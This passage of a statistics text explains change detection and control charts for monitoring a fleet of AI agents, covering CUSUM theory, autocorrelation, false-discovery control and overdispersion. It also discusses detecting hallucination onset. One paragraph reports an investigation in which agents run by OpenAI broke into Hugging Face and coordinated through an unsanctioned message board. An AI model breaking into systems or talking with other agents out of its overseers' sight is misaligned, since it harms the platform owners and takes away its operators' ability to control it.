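Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, looked for the alarm rule with the shortest average delay after a change, among all rules whose ARL0 is at least some fixed value. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, with the least favourable time for the change and the least favourable results before it. For a one-sided CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the total is at zero, which is also the starting total usually used to calculate its ARLs.

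Lorden proved that Page's rule is asymptotically optimal, so its delay approaches the best possible as the ARL0 grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly optimal, so no rule with the same ARL0 has a shorter worst-case delay. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a different proof of the same result. Yakir (1997), in *A Note on Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describes Ritov's proof as treating monitoring as a game against nature. Nature sees the results so far and times the change to make detection hardest, and the CUSUM is the statistician's best reply.

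These theorems have strict conditions, the first of which is that the results are independent. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM with an intended ARL0 of 200 points. When half of each deviation carries over to the next point on average, the actual ARL0 is 38.

The user must also know the distributions before and after the change. If the agents learn, even the distribution before a fault may drift. Finally, there must be a single, lasting change. Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, notes that the CUSUM is not necessarily optimal when a process returns to normal by itself.

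Which rule is optimal also depends on how the worst case is measured. Yakir recounts that in 1985 Pollak judged rules by their average delay given that no false alarm had yet occurred. This measure still assumes the least favourable time for the change, but no longer the least favourable results before it. By this measure, a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is asymptotically optimal. It combines the evidence for all possible starting dates of the change, while the CUSUM uses only the strongest.

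### Detecting the start of a hallucination

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, June 2026) argued that operators should use change detection to monitor deployed language models, for example to notice a change in how often they hallucinate, or make statements up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the idea within a single text. The points are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, and the change occurs at the first token of a hallucination.

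Itkin used 2,700 generated texts. Human annotators had marked at least one hallucination in 943 of them. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. Itkin set every detector to an ARL0 of 100 tokens and compared their delays.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
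| Linear model, each token by itself | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear model, each token by itself | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm on its output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Itkin argues that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, works as a CUSUM whose log-likelihood ratio is learned in training instead of computed from a formula. Its detection delay of 11 to 13 tokens is less than half that of the linear baseline. Most of the gain, however, comes from the nonlinear model's better scoring of individual tokens. This accounts for about 13 of the 19 tokens between the slowest and fastest detectors in the table. Accumulating evidence accounts for another 4.5, and the remaining 2 are within statistical noise.

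A textbook CUSUM did worse than all of them, with a delay of about 41 tokens. It assumed that the 33 measurements were normally distributed and independent, which they are not. The condition that the user knows both distributions therefore matters in practice.

The delays also understate how slow the detectors are, because they leave out the onsets that a detector missed. The fastest detector caught the smallest share of onsets, and it may have caught mainly the easy ones. When Itkin counted each miss or premature alarm as the longest possible delay, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. False alarms are also frequent. The texts average about 126 tokens, so an ARL0 of 100 means more than one false alarm per text.

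Itkin compares these results with a theoretical minimum based on Lorden's work, which is the logarithm of the ARL0 divided by the average log-likelihood ratio that each point contributes after the change. Here that is ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The formula becomes exact only when false alarms are very rare, and at ordinary settings a chart can detect a change sooner than the formula gives. For the fleet's one-sigma shift, the formula gives ln 465/0.5, or 12.3 days, while the CUSUM takes 10.4. Still, the ninefold gap between Itkin's results and the minimum is too large for the approximation to explain. Itkin attributes most of it, a factor of 4.5, to evidence in the measurements that the network's single score doesn't capture, and finds that neither recalibrating the score nor adding more measurements helps much.

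The condition that a change must last is also hard to meet. Hallucinated passages in this collection average about 11 tokens, and even when the best detector catches one, the alarm tends to come around when the passage ends.

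## What a stationary baseline is

The Shewhart chart's ARL0 of 370 days and the CUSUM chart's ARL0 of 465 days are both calculated for an idealised process. The calculations assume that the mean and spread never change, each day's result is independent of the others, the results follow a normal distribution, and the user knows the baseline exactly. Stationarity covers only some of these assumptions, although people often call such a process "stationary".

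### Strict and weak stationarity

A series is strictly stationary if shifting every date by the same amount changes none of its probabilities. For any set of days t₁, …, tₙ and any delay s, the results X(t₁), …, X(tₙ) must have the same joint distribution as X(t₁ + s), …, X(tₙ + s). For example, the results for Monday, Tuesday and Friday of one week must have the same joint distribution as the results for the same three days a week or a year later.

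Weak stationarity requires only that the mean and variance are the same every day, that the variance is finite, and that the covariance between two days' results depends only on how far apart the days are. A strictly stationary series with a finite variance is also weakly stationary. The reverse is not true in general, but it holds when the results are jointly normal, because means and covariances determine a joint normal distribution.

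The difference between weak and strict stationarity can affect false alarms. Suppose the standardised deviation z has a standard normal distribution on odd days and is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, on even days. All days are independent. The mean is always 0 and the variance always 1, so the series is weakly stationary. But only the odd days can produce a point outside three-sigma limits, so the ARL0 is about 740 days, instead of the 370 it would be if z were standard normal every day.

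Stationarity requires a constant mean and a constant spread. Neither definition requires independent days, a normal distribution or any knowledge on the user's part. Independence, a known distribution and known parameters are additional assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

### Stationary or independent

Independence and stationarity are the easiest of these to confuse. The table below shows daily failures in two fleets. On any given day, chance adds or removes the same number of failures in both. In the first fleet, half of each day's deviation from the mean of 40 carries over to the next day, as might happen if the agents store wrong answers and staff gradually delete them. In the second, nothing carries over, but the expected number of failures rises by one a day.

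| Day | Chance effect | Stationary but autocorrelated | Independent but drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | +2 | 46 | 43 |
| 3 | −5 | 38 | 37 |
| 4 | −3 | 36 | 40 |
| 5 | +6 | 44 | 50 |
| 6 | +2 | 44 | 47 |
| 7 | −6 | 36 | 40 |
| 8 | −4 | 34 | 43 |

The stationary fleet's average falls from 42 failures in the first four days to 39.5 in the last four, although nothing about the fleet has changed. The drifting fleet's average rises from 42 to 45, a rise that chance alone could easily produce. Eight days are too few to tell the two fleets apart.

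A trend can also distort the usual check for dependence, which is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. If a fleet's expected failures climb steadily from 40 to 52 over 100 days, the calculated correlation between neighbouring days is about 0.25, even if the days are independent. This happens because the early days are mostly below the overall average and the late ones mostly above it, so neighbours resemble each other. A user who takes this for ordinary autocorrelation will expect the fleet to return to a mean, which it won't do while the trend continues.

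Some changes in the mean are harmless because they are predictable. If Mondays are always worse, the series is not stationary, but the user can give each weekday its own centre line.

### Spread and distribution

The spread can change while the mean stays the same. Suppose the fleet's workload falls from 400 tasks a day to 178 and nobody recalculates the limits. The true sigma is then 1.5 times its old value, so the old limits are only two sigma from the centre line. The chart will give an alarm about every 22 days, even though each task's chance of failing hasn't changed.

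The shape of the distribution matters most when each point is a single measurement. Suppose the company plots the time taken by one randomly chosen task each day, and these times are exponentially distributed (many short, a few very long) with a mean of 10 minutes. The standard deviation is also 10 minutes, so the upper limit is 40 minutes and the lower limit is below zero. A time over 40 minutes has probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which gives an ARL0 of 55 days. If an engineer then halves the mean time, the probability falls to e⁻⁸ and the ARL rises to about 3,000 days. The chart then gives fewer alarms after the change than before it, and Zwetsloot and colleagues call such a chart ARL-biased.

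The statistician Donald Wheeler argues that three-sigma limits also suit skewed data, because nearly all the points from an unchanged process fall inside them. In this example, 98% do. Zwetsloot and colleagues object that this argument leaves out how well the chart detects changes. The example supports their objection, since the chart almost never signals when the mean halves. They also warn against transforming Phase I data to look normal before checking for stability, because doing so can hide informative outliers.

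### When the baseline is an estimate

Even when a process is stationary, the user must estimate its baseline from limited data. The average of m independent Phase I points has a standard error of σ/√m. With 16 days of data from the fleet, this is 0.25σ, or 1.5 failures a day, so a company whose true baseline is 40 failures a day might well estimate it at 38.5.

An error in the centre line has the same effect on the chart as a real shift of the same size, so the ARLs after small shifts also show how soon, on average, a poor estimate will lead to a false alarm. The error affects the CUSUM chart much more than the Shewhart chart, because the CUSUM chart adds it up every day.

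| Phase I days | Typical error in the mean | Shewhart ARL0 | CUSUM ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 |
| 16 | 0.25 sigma | 281 | 139 |
| 100 | 0.1 sigma | 353 | about 350 |
| 400 | 0.05 sigma | 366 | about 430 |
| Known baseline | 0 | 370 | 465 |

Siegmund's approximation gives the CUSUM figures for 100 and 400 days. The typical error is one standard error, and about a third of users will have a larger error. With 16 days of data, about one user in 20 will be off by more than half a sigma, which brings the CUSUM's ARL0 below 38 days. Grading more tasks each day does not help, because it reduces the error in the failure rate and sigma by the same factor, and the chart responds to their ratio.

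A baseline that is too high delays the detection of real faults. If the company sets it at 41.5 failures, a true one-sigma rise appears as only 0.75 sigma, and the CUSUM takes about 17 days to detect it instead of 10.

The binomial formula gives the fleet's sigma directly from its failure rate. For measurements such as the average time per task, the user has to estimate sigma as well as the mean, and with 16 points the typical error in sigma is about 18%. If the estimate is 18% too low, the Shewhart limits sit at 2.46 true sigma and the chart gives a false alarm about every 70 points. If it is 18% too high, false alarms come only about every 2,500 points, but the chart will miss many real changes.

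### Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate

A user can consider the ARL0 averaged over every Phase I sample that could have been drawn, or the ARL0 of the one chart the company has. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, argue for the second, which they call conditional performance, because companies usually estimate a baseline once and keep it for some time.

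The average ARL0 can be misleading. For the upper total of the fleet's CUSUM, Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL0 of about 940 days with a correct baseline. If the baseline is 0.25 sigma too low, the ARL0 is about 140 days, and if it is 0.25 sigma too high, about 9,200. The average of 140 and 9,200 is nearly 4,700, although one of the two charts gives false alarms almost seven times as often as planned. Gandy and Kvaløy point out that correcting h so that the average ARL0 matches its target makes matters slightly worse. The very long runs dominate the average, so the correction produces more charts with short runs.

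They simulated a one-sided CUSUM that would have an ARL0 of 100 points if the baseline were known. When they estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 points, only about half of the charts had an ARL0 of at least 100, and more than a fifth had one below 50. In a simpler case where only the mean was unknown, estimating it still had a substantial effect with 1,000 points.

Their remedy uses the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty of a sample by drawing artificial samples from it. The procedure estimates the baseline from the real data, generates many artificial Phase I samples of the same size, and estimates a new baseline from each. Because the distribution that produced the artificial data is known, the procedure can calculate how far each resulting h falls short of the value needed for an ARL0 of 100. It then raises the real h by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the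 artificial samples.

With 50 points of normal data, close to 90% of the adjusted charts had an ARL0 of at least 100, and the delay in detecting a real shift grew only slightly. When the data were exponential but the bootstrap assumed a normal distribution, the guarantee failed. Drawing the artificial samples from the observed values worked better, particularly with 500 points. The method can correct for having too few points from a fixed distribution, but not for a distribution that changes, because every artificial sample comes from the same estimated baseline.

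### How much data is enough

According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, a chart usually needs an impractically large Phase I sample to perform as it would if the user knew the baseline. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (Tran, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for one specialised case, a CUSUM for the ratio of two measurements in a short production run. With at least 100 groups of Phase I measurements, the bias in the average time to a false alarm stays near 1%. But this bias is an average over many possible samples, so an individual chart can be much further off. Tran also counts run lengths only up to the planned end of production, which excludes the extremely long runs.

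Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, describe how manufacturers often treat an uncertain estimate as fixed once they pass it to the next decision. Manufacturers use the Phase I standard deviation both to set control limits and to assess capability, so one poor estimate can mislead a company about whether its process is stable and whether it is good enough.

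Cleaning the data can also introduce error. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise removing unusual points only when they have an assignable cause. If a user deletes every point beyond two sigma regardless of cause, the estimate of sigma from normally distributed data will be about 12% too low, and three-sigma limits based on it will give a false alarm about every 120 points instead of every 370. They also recommend establishing stability before fitting any distribution, since a curve fitted to data from several different states of the process doesn't describe any of them.

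Collecting data for longer helps only while the process is stable. Suppose the fleet's failure rate drifts by one sigma every 100 days. After 100 days of Phase I, the chance error in the average is only 0.1 sigma, but the average describes the middle of the period and is already half a sigma out of date. After 16 days, the average is less than 0.1 sigma out of date, but the chance error is 0.25 sigma. The combined error is smallest, at about 0.23 sigma, with about 27 days of data, and it grows every day once monitoring starts. At this rate of drift, no amount of past data can reduce the error to the 0.1 sigma that 100 days of a stable process would give.

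### Autocorrelation and false alarms

Many real processes are autocorrelated. Alwan and Roberts found in 1988 that more than 70% of the processes they studied were autocorrelated, as cited in *Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes* (Prajapati, 2013). Failures in agents with memories are likely to be autocorrelated too, since a wrong account number stored on Monday can still cause failures on Thursday.

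The standard model is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new independent disturbance:

X(t) − μ = φ(X(t − 1) − μ) + ε(t).

The stationary fleet in the table of eight days follows this rule with φ = 0.5. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the process keeps returning to its mean and can be stationary. The correlation between points j steps apart is φʲ, and the variance of the process is 1/(1 − φ²) times that of the disturbances.

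For a Shewhart chart, positive autocorrelation is almost harmless if the user knows the true long-run sigma. The same share of points, 0.27%, falls outside the limits, but these points come in clusters, so the average wait for the first one is longer. *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) cites a 1995 proof by Wolfgang Schmid that the ARL0 of any autocorrelated normal process is longer than that of an independent one. *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts* (Mulder, Morris and Martin, 2003) calculates how far the user could tighten the limits and still have an ARL0 of 370. At φ = 0.5, the limits would move only from 3 sigma to 2.98.

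The harm comes from the usual way of estimating sigma. With one measurement per point, people commonly estimate it from the differences between neighbouring points. When neighbouring points are similar, these differences are small, and the estimate is only √(1 − φ) times the true value. The last column of the table shows the effect on three-sigma limits based on this estimate.

| φ | Limit that keeps the ARL0 at 370, in true sigmas | Sigma estimated from neighbours, as a share of true sigma | Points outside the resulting limits |
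|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 100% | 0.27% |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 84% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 71% | 3.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.93 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 32% | 34% |

This conflicts with the advice to base the limits on short-term scatter. Doing so keeps real changes from inflating the limits, but it also leaves out the slow, ordinary variation of an autocorrelated process, which then causes false alarms. The binomial formula has a similar weakness because it allows only for chance variation within a day, not for anything that carries over from the day before.

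Positive autocorrelation causes extra false alarms on a CUSUM chart even when its sigma is right. The variance of a sum of many AR(1) points is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times that of a sum of independent ones. At φ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the running total wanders about 1.7 times as far by chance. This is why the ARL0 in Bourazas's example fell from 200 points to 38. VanBrackle and Reynolds (1997), in *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation*, calculated run lengths for an AR(1) process with additional random error. According to Prajapati's summary of their results, positive correlation can shorten the ARL0 and the time to detect small and moderate shifts, but lengthen the time to detect large ones. Quicker detection of small shifts is no real gain if the chart also signals more often when nothing has changed.

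Negative autocorrelation makes CUSUM false alarms rarer. The operator who corrects a machine by the full amount of every miss produces a series with a correlation of −0.5 between successive errors. These errors cancel when the CUSUM adds them up, so the chart will hardly ever signal the extra variance that the corrections cause.

Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove a limit on the damage that dependence can do to a Shewhart chart. Let α be the probability of a false alarm at each point. Whatever the dependence, the probability of an alarm within the first m points is at most mα, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Adding up the remaining probabilities of no alarm gives

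ARL0 ≥ 1/(2α) + 1/2.

For α = 0.0027, this is about 186 points. Dependence alone can therefore cut the guaranteed ARL0 by at most half, and the worst case is artificial, with the first alarm equally likely to come at any of the first 370 points. If the probability of a false alarm at each point is never more than α, whatever happened before, the bound returns to 1/α, or 370. Both results require the user to have the right α, and a poor estimate of sigma makes α wrong.

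One remedy for autocorrelation is to predict each point from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, or residuals, which are independent if the model is right. Wieringa found that this works best when the autocorrelation is negative. When it is positive, the predictions start to follow a real shift, so the residuals show less of it. With φ = 0.5, the first residual after a shift shows all of it, but later ones show only half. A three-sigma chart of the residuals then takes about 124 points on average to signal a one-sigma shift. A chart of the original data with slightly tighter limits takes only a little longer than the 44 points it would need if the data were independent.

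### Is a control chart a hypothesis test?

These error rates all rest on treating a control chart as a statistical test repeated at every point. In Nguyen and Wang's formulation, the hypothesis is that the process still has its baseline distribution, and the chart gives an alarm when the data reject that hypothesis at level α. On this reading, a false alarm is one given when the hypothesis is true, so the term has a definite meaning only if the baseline is stable.

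W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught Shewhart's methods to Japanese managers after the Second World War, rejected this reading. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he argued that it is wrong to attach a probability to a false alarm, because no real process is perfectly steady. He saw a stable process as something a company achieves by removing assignable causes one by one. Wheeler has taken a similar position. Both treat the chart as a tool for finding out whether a process is stable, so it cannot require stability at the start. Shewhart's practice supports them, since he justified his limits by experience and, as Zwetsloot and colleagues note, was mainly concerned with fixed sets of past data.

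In *Controversies and Contradictions in Statistical Process Control* (2000), William Woodall argued that the two sides of the dispute were often talking about different phases. In Phase I there is no established baseline to test, and the user explores the data with the chart. In Phase II the user has a baseline, and monitoring closely resembles repeated testing. Woodall also defended the mathematical models, because without them nobody could compare one chart with another.

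This distinction resolves much of the argument. Zwetsloot and colleagues, who include Woodall, still divide the phases in the same way. They consider the ARL meaningless in Phase I, where the data set is already complete, and judge a Phase I chart by how well it separates points that belong to the baseline from those that do not.

Deming was right that an ARL0 of 370 days is not a forecast for any real fleet, but the figure is still useful for comparison. The Western Electric rules lower it to 92 days under the same idealised conditions, so they will probably add false alarms in practice too.

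The two readings differ most over a process that never settles. If the chart is a test, its hypothesis is false from the start. An alarm is bound to come, and it will be correct, but the user will learn nothing new from it. As a partial solution, Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest detecting only changes large enough to matter. When a process is comfortably within its specification, the user can do this by widening the Shewhart limits or raising the CUSUM's k.

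Deming would read the repeated alarms as evidence that the process is unpredictable and that last month's failure rate is a poor guide to next month's. He would have the company find the causes and remove them, but for a fleet of agents that could mean giving up improvements the company wants.

### Box's wandering process

George Box, a statistician known for his work on time series, doubted that stability was the natural reference point. In *Statistical Control by Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment* (1997), he and Alberto Luceño argued that real processes wander unless somebody keeps adjusting them, because machines wear, materials vary and conditions change, and a company cannot remove every such cause.

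A simple model of this kind lets the level of the process move a little after every point. Each result is the current level plus a random error with variance σ², and a fraction λ of that error stays in the level for good. With λ = 0 the process is stationary. With any larger λ it has no fixed mean to return to. The variance of the difference between two results m days apart is

σ²[1 + (1 − λ)² + (m − 1)λ²].

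For a stationary, independent process, the variance of the difference between two days' values is 2σ², however far apart the days are. For a wandering process with λ = 0.2, it is 1.64σ² for neighbouring days, 2σ² for days ten apart and 5.6σ² for days 100 apart. The wandering process is hard to distinguish from a stable one over a week or two, but after 100 days its level is typically two sigma from where it started, which for the fleet is 12 failures a day.

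Box's remedy was regular adjustment. Shewhart warned against reacting to ordinary variation, but small adjustments add little variance to a stable process and keep a wandering one from drifting away. If the operator of a stable machine corrects a fraction g of each miss, the variance of the output becomes 2σ²/(2 − g). A full correction doubles the variance, but a 20% correction adds only 11%. If the process wanders with λ = 0.2, the same 20% correction keeps the variance of the output at σ². Without adjustment, the variance of the level grows by 0.04σ² a day without limit.

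Adjustment requires a control with a known effect, such as the temperature setting of an oven. Rewriting the agents' instructions does not qualify, because nobody can predict how much a new sentence will change the failure rate. A company could instead vary the share of tasks that people check before delivery. That would steady the number of failures that reach its clients, although the agents' own failure rate would continue to drift.

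For a process that never settles, Box's view implies that the user should model the ordinary wandering and chart the prediction errors, so that the baseline moves with the data. An alarm then signals a change that the wandering does not explain. The user must decide how much movement counts as ordinary, and a slow deterioration may fall within that allowance.

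## Turning a population of agents into a number to chart

A control chart needs a single number for each point in time. For the fleet, that number has so far been the share of all tasks that failed. This share pools every agent and every kind of task, and the binomial formula for its sigma treats the task results as independent.

### One chart or a thousand

Suppose the company grows to 1,000 agents, each finishing 400 tasks a day. It can plot one failure rate for all 400,000 tasks, or give each agent its own chart with the familiar limits of 5.5% and 14.5%. If the results are independent, sigma for the pooled rate is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400,000), or 0.047 percentage points, and the pooled chart's limits are 9.86% and 10.14%.

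| Change | Rise in the pooled rate | In sigmas of the pooled rate | In sigmas of each affected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent fails every task | 0.09 points | 1.9 | 60 |
| 32 agents go from 10% to 14.5% | 0.14 points | 3.0 | 3 |
| All agents go from 10% to 10.2% | 0.20 points | 4.2 | 0.13 |

A fault that shifts m out of K agents by δ of their own sigmas shifts the pooled rate by mδ/√K of its sigmas. The pooled chart is therefore more sensitive than the individual charts when a fault affects more than about √K agents, which is 32 here, and less sensitive when it affects fewer. A single agent can fail every task without setting off the pooled chart.

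Statisticians study this choice as multi-stream change detection. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) distinguish raising one alarm for the whole system from finding which streams have changed. To raise one alarm, a user can run a CUSUM for each agent and signal when the sum of the CUSUMs is too large. Because no CUSUM can fall below zero, agents doing well cannot cancel out those doing badly, as they can in the pooled rate. The changes can also start on different days.

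Halme and Koivunen compared six detection methods on 100 simulated streams. The change affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams, with the same total strength of evidence each time. Methods that discount weak evidence from individual streams detected the change fastest when it affected only one stream. A method that shrinks all the estimated shifts towards zero improved as the number of affected streams increased. A company seldom knows how many agents a fault will affect, so it could run one method of each kind in parallel.

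Charting each agent separately shows which agents to investigate, but it also produces many false alarms. With three-sigma limits, each chart gives a false alarm on 0.27% of days, so 1,000 charts give an average of about 2.7 false alarms a day. If the agents are independent, only about 7% of days have no false alarms.

Wider limits reduce the number of false alarms. The company would have to set L at about 4.7 to get back to one false alarm in 370 days across all 1,000 charts. An agent whose failure rate rose by three sigma would then take 22 days on average to trigger an alarm, instead of two.

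### Controlling the share of false alarms

A less drastic approach tolerates some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. On a day when 30 agents have truly changed, 2.7 false alarms among 33 do little harm, but when no agent has changed, every alarm wastes time. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged agents that have not changed, counted as zero when the user flags none.

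The standard way to control this rate is a procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg. The user calculates a p-value for each agent, which is the probability that an unchanged agent would produce a result at least as extreme. The user then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at most αr/K, and flags the first r agents. With 1,000 agents and α = 0.1, a single unusual agent needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, or a deviation of about 3.9 sigma. If 20 agents look unusual together, each needs only 0.002, or about 3.1 sigma.

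This controls the error on one fixed day, but monitoring repeats every day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any scheme with a finite ARL0, however long, has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. If no agent ever changes and the user waits for the first alarm, a finite ARL0 means that the alarm will come, and every change it reports will be false.

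Dividing the error by the expected length of monitoring gives a ratio called "error over patience". A user who will monitor for at most 90 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% sets α, the limit on this ratio, to 0.1/90. Each agent has a running measure of evidence, which can be the exponential of a CUSUM built from log-likelihood ratios. The user ranks the K agents by evidence and flags the top r, where r is the largest number for which the r-th agent's evidence is at least K/(αr). With 1,000 agents, that threshold is 900,000/r.

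On a CUSUM designed for a one-sigma shift, an agent flagged alone must reach a total of ln 900,000, or 13.7, instead of the usual h of 5. If ten agents change together, each must reach 11.4. The total grows by half a sigma a day after such a shift, so detection takes very roughly 27 days for one agent and 23 for ten, compared with 10 on an uncorrected chart. Part of this delay arises because the guarantee is cautious. By Siegmund's approximation, 1,000 independent one-sided CUSUMs with h at about 11 would have a combined ARL0 of 370 days and would detect the shift in 22 days.

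The method of Dandapanthula and Ramdas allows dependence between agents, provided each agent's evidence remains valid given the past results of all the others. Agents that fail on the same day because of a shared outage can meet this condition if their baseline allows for outages. The condition may not hold when agents pass stored errors to one another, because one agent's failures on Monday then help to predict another's on Tuesday.

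### Why agents are not independent samples

Besides sharing tools and notes, agents on the same underlying model tend to misread the same documents. The effect on the pooled failure rate follows from the variance of a sum. Let each of n results have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

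(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose the original fleet runs 400 tasks a day, with a correlation of only 0.01 between tasks on the same day. If one task fails, the chance that another fails is 10.9% instead of 10%, a difference nobody would notice by reading the logs. The factor in brackets is 4.99, so the true standard error is 2.2 times the binomial one, or 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.5. The three-sigma limits are therefore only 1.34 true standard errors from the centre line, and an unchanged fleet will fall outside them on about 18% of days.

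More data hardly helps, because as n grows, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With ρ = 0.01, 400 tasks give as much information about the average as 80 independent ones, and 400,000 tasks give as much as 100. The standard error never falls below 3 percentage points, because results across the whole fleet rise and fall together from day to day.

It is also hard to be sure that agents are acting independently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was running. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, according to CPO Magazine's account of the investigation, although none was supposed to be able to communicate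 with the others. Counting them as 1,200 independent samples would therefore have been wrong.

On individual charts, correlation makes false alarms cluster. Many days have none, and on a few days dozens of agents cross their limits at once. If each agent's own sigma is right, the average is still 2.7 false alarms a day, because averages add up whether or not the results are independent. An engineer who sees a cluster should look first for something the agents have in common.

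### Overdispersion and Laney's correction

Statisticians call proportions overdispersed when they vary more than the binomial distribution predicts. The problem is worst in large samples, where binomial limits become very narrow. With 400,000 tasks a day, the limits are only 0.14 points from the centre line, and even a tiny correlation makes them useless. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, a study of control data from toxicology, uses the same variance factor for groups of 18,000, where a correlation of 0.00011 triples the variance. Three-sigma binomial limits would then produce false alarms about 8% of the time.

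*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a real example from British emergency departments. It charts the weekly share of patients seen within four hours over 20 weeks, with about 280,000 attendances a week. The average is 95.3%, and the binomial limits are about 0.12 percentage points on either side. Sixteen of the 20 weeks fall outside these limits, so managers who took the chart literally would look for an assignable cause in each of those weeks.

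David Laney, a quality engineer, published a correction in 2002. It starts from advice by Donald Wheeler to measure the variation instead of assuming it, as Laney recalls in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each proportion to a standardised deviation z, using the binomial sigma for that day's number of tasks.
2. Average the absolute differences between successive values of z and divide by 1.128, which is the average difference between two independent standard normal values. Call the result σ_z.
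3. Put the limits at p̄ ± 3σ_p σ_z, where p̄ is the average proportion and σ_p the binomial sigma.

If the data are binomial, σ_z is close to 1 and the limits change little. For the emergency departments, σ_z is about 10.7, which widens the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. A correlation of 0.0004 between patients in the same week would be enough to make σ_z this large.

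For the fleet of 400 tasks with ρ = 0.01, σ_z is about 2.2, and the limits run from zero to 20%. False alarms return to their nominal rate, but the chart loses most of its power. If the failure rate doubled to 20%, the chart would have about an even chance of raising an alarm on the first day, instead of being nearly certain to. The loss reflects the data, because a rise of a few points on one day is weak evidence of a fault if the fleet's rate often swings by 3 points for no particular reason.

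A company can recover some sensitivity by plotting each agent's failure rate minus the average of the others. Swings shared by all agents then largely cancel, so a fault in one agent stands out more clearly. This chart cannot detect a fault that affects every agent equally, so the company still needs the pooled chart.

Healthcare regulators face the same problem when they compare hospitals. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* reports an audit in which the standard formula made several hospitals look like outliers. After the analysts corrected for a variance 4.39 times as large as expected, they flagged only two hospitals, one as worse than expected and one as better. A company that ranks its agents by failure rate each month should expect similar false outliers.

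Laney's correction also has weaknesses. It treats all variation between neighbouring days as common-cause variation, so if a search service breaks every few days during Phase I, the correction widens the limits to accommodate the breakdowns. It also estimates sigma from neighbouring points, so its limits are still too narrow when the data are positively autocorrelated. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (2021) proposes a method for baseline proportions that vary over time and reports performance problems with other common methods.

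In *The I′-chart*, Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) describe a related chart that also works for measurements such as the average time per task. For proportions, its limits match Laney's. They warn that a few extreme points can inflate the differences between neighbouring points, so their software discards very large differences before it calculates sigma. They also warn that limits based on fewer than about 20 to 25 points are unreliable.

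Even if the results were independent, a very large fleet would cause trouble. A lasting rise from 10% to 10.2% would trigger an alarm on the 400,000-task chart on the first day nearly nine times out of ten. The change would be real, but a client who sends 50 tasks a day would see only one extra failure every ten days. Laney's correction is the wrong remedy because the extra failures do not come from day-to-day scatter. The company has to decide how large a rise matters. If it chooses half a percentage point, it can add that to the three-sigma margin and set the limits at about 9.4% and 10.6%.

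### When the mix changes

The fleet's failure rate can climb from 10% to 14%, as in the earlier example, simply because the fleet receives more contracts. The table shows the arithmetic for a fleet that gets 6% of invoices and 26% of contracts wrong and then receives twice as many contracts.

| | Baseline | New mix, same agents | New mix, better agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 320 tasks, 6% fail | 240 tasks, 6% fail | 240 tasks, 5% fail |
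| Contracts | 80 tasks, 26% fail | 160 tasks, 26% fail | 160 tasks, 24% fail |
| All tasks | 10% | 14% | 12.6% |

In the last column, the agents have improved at both kinds of work, but the overall rate is still higher than before. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

A change in the mix of agents has the same effect. Suppose 800 experienced agents fail 8% of their tasks and 200 new ones fail 18%, for an average of 10%. If the company adds another 200 new agents, the average rises to 11.3%, although no existing agent has changed. If results are independent and each agent does 400 tasks, the new average is far outside the limits of the pooled chart.

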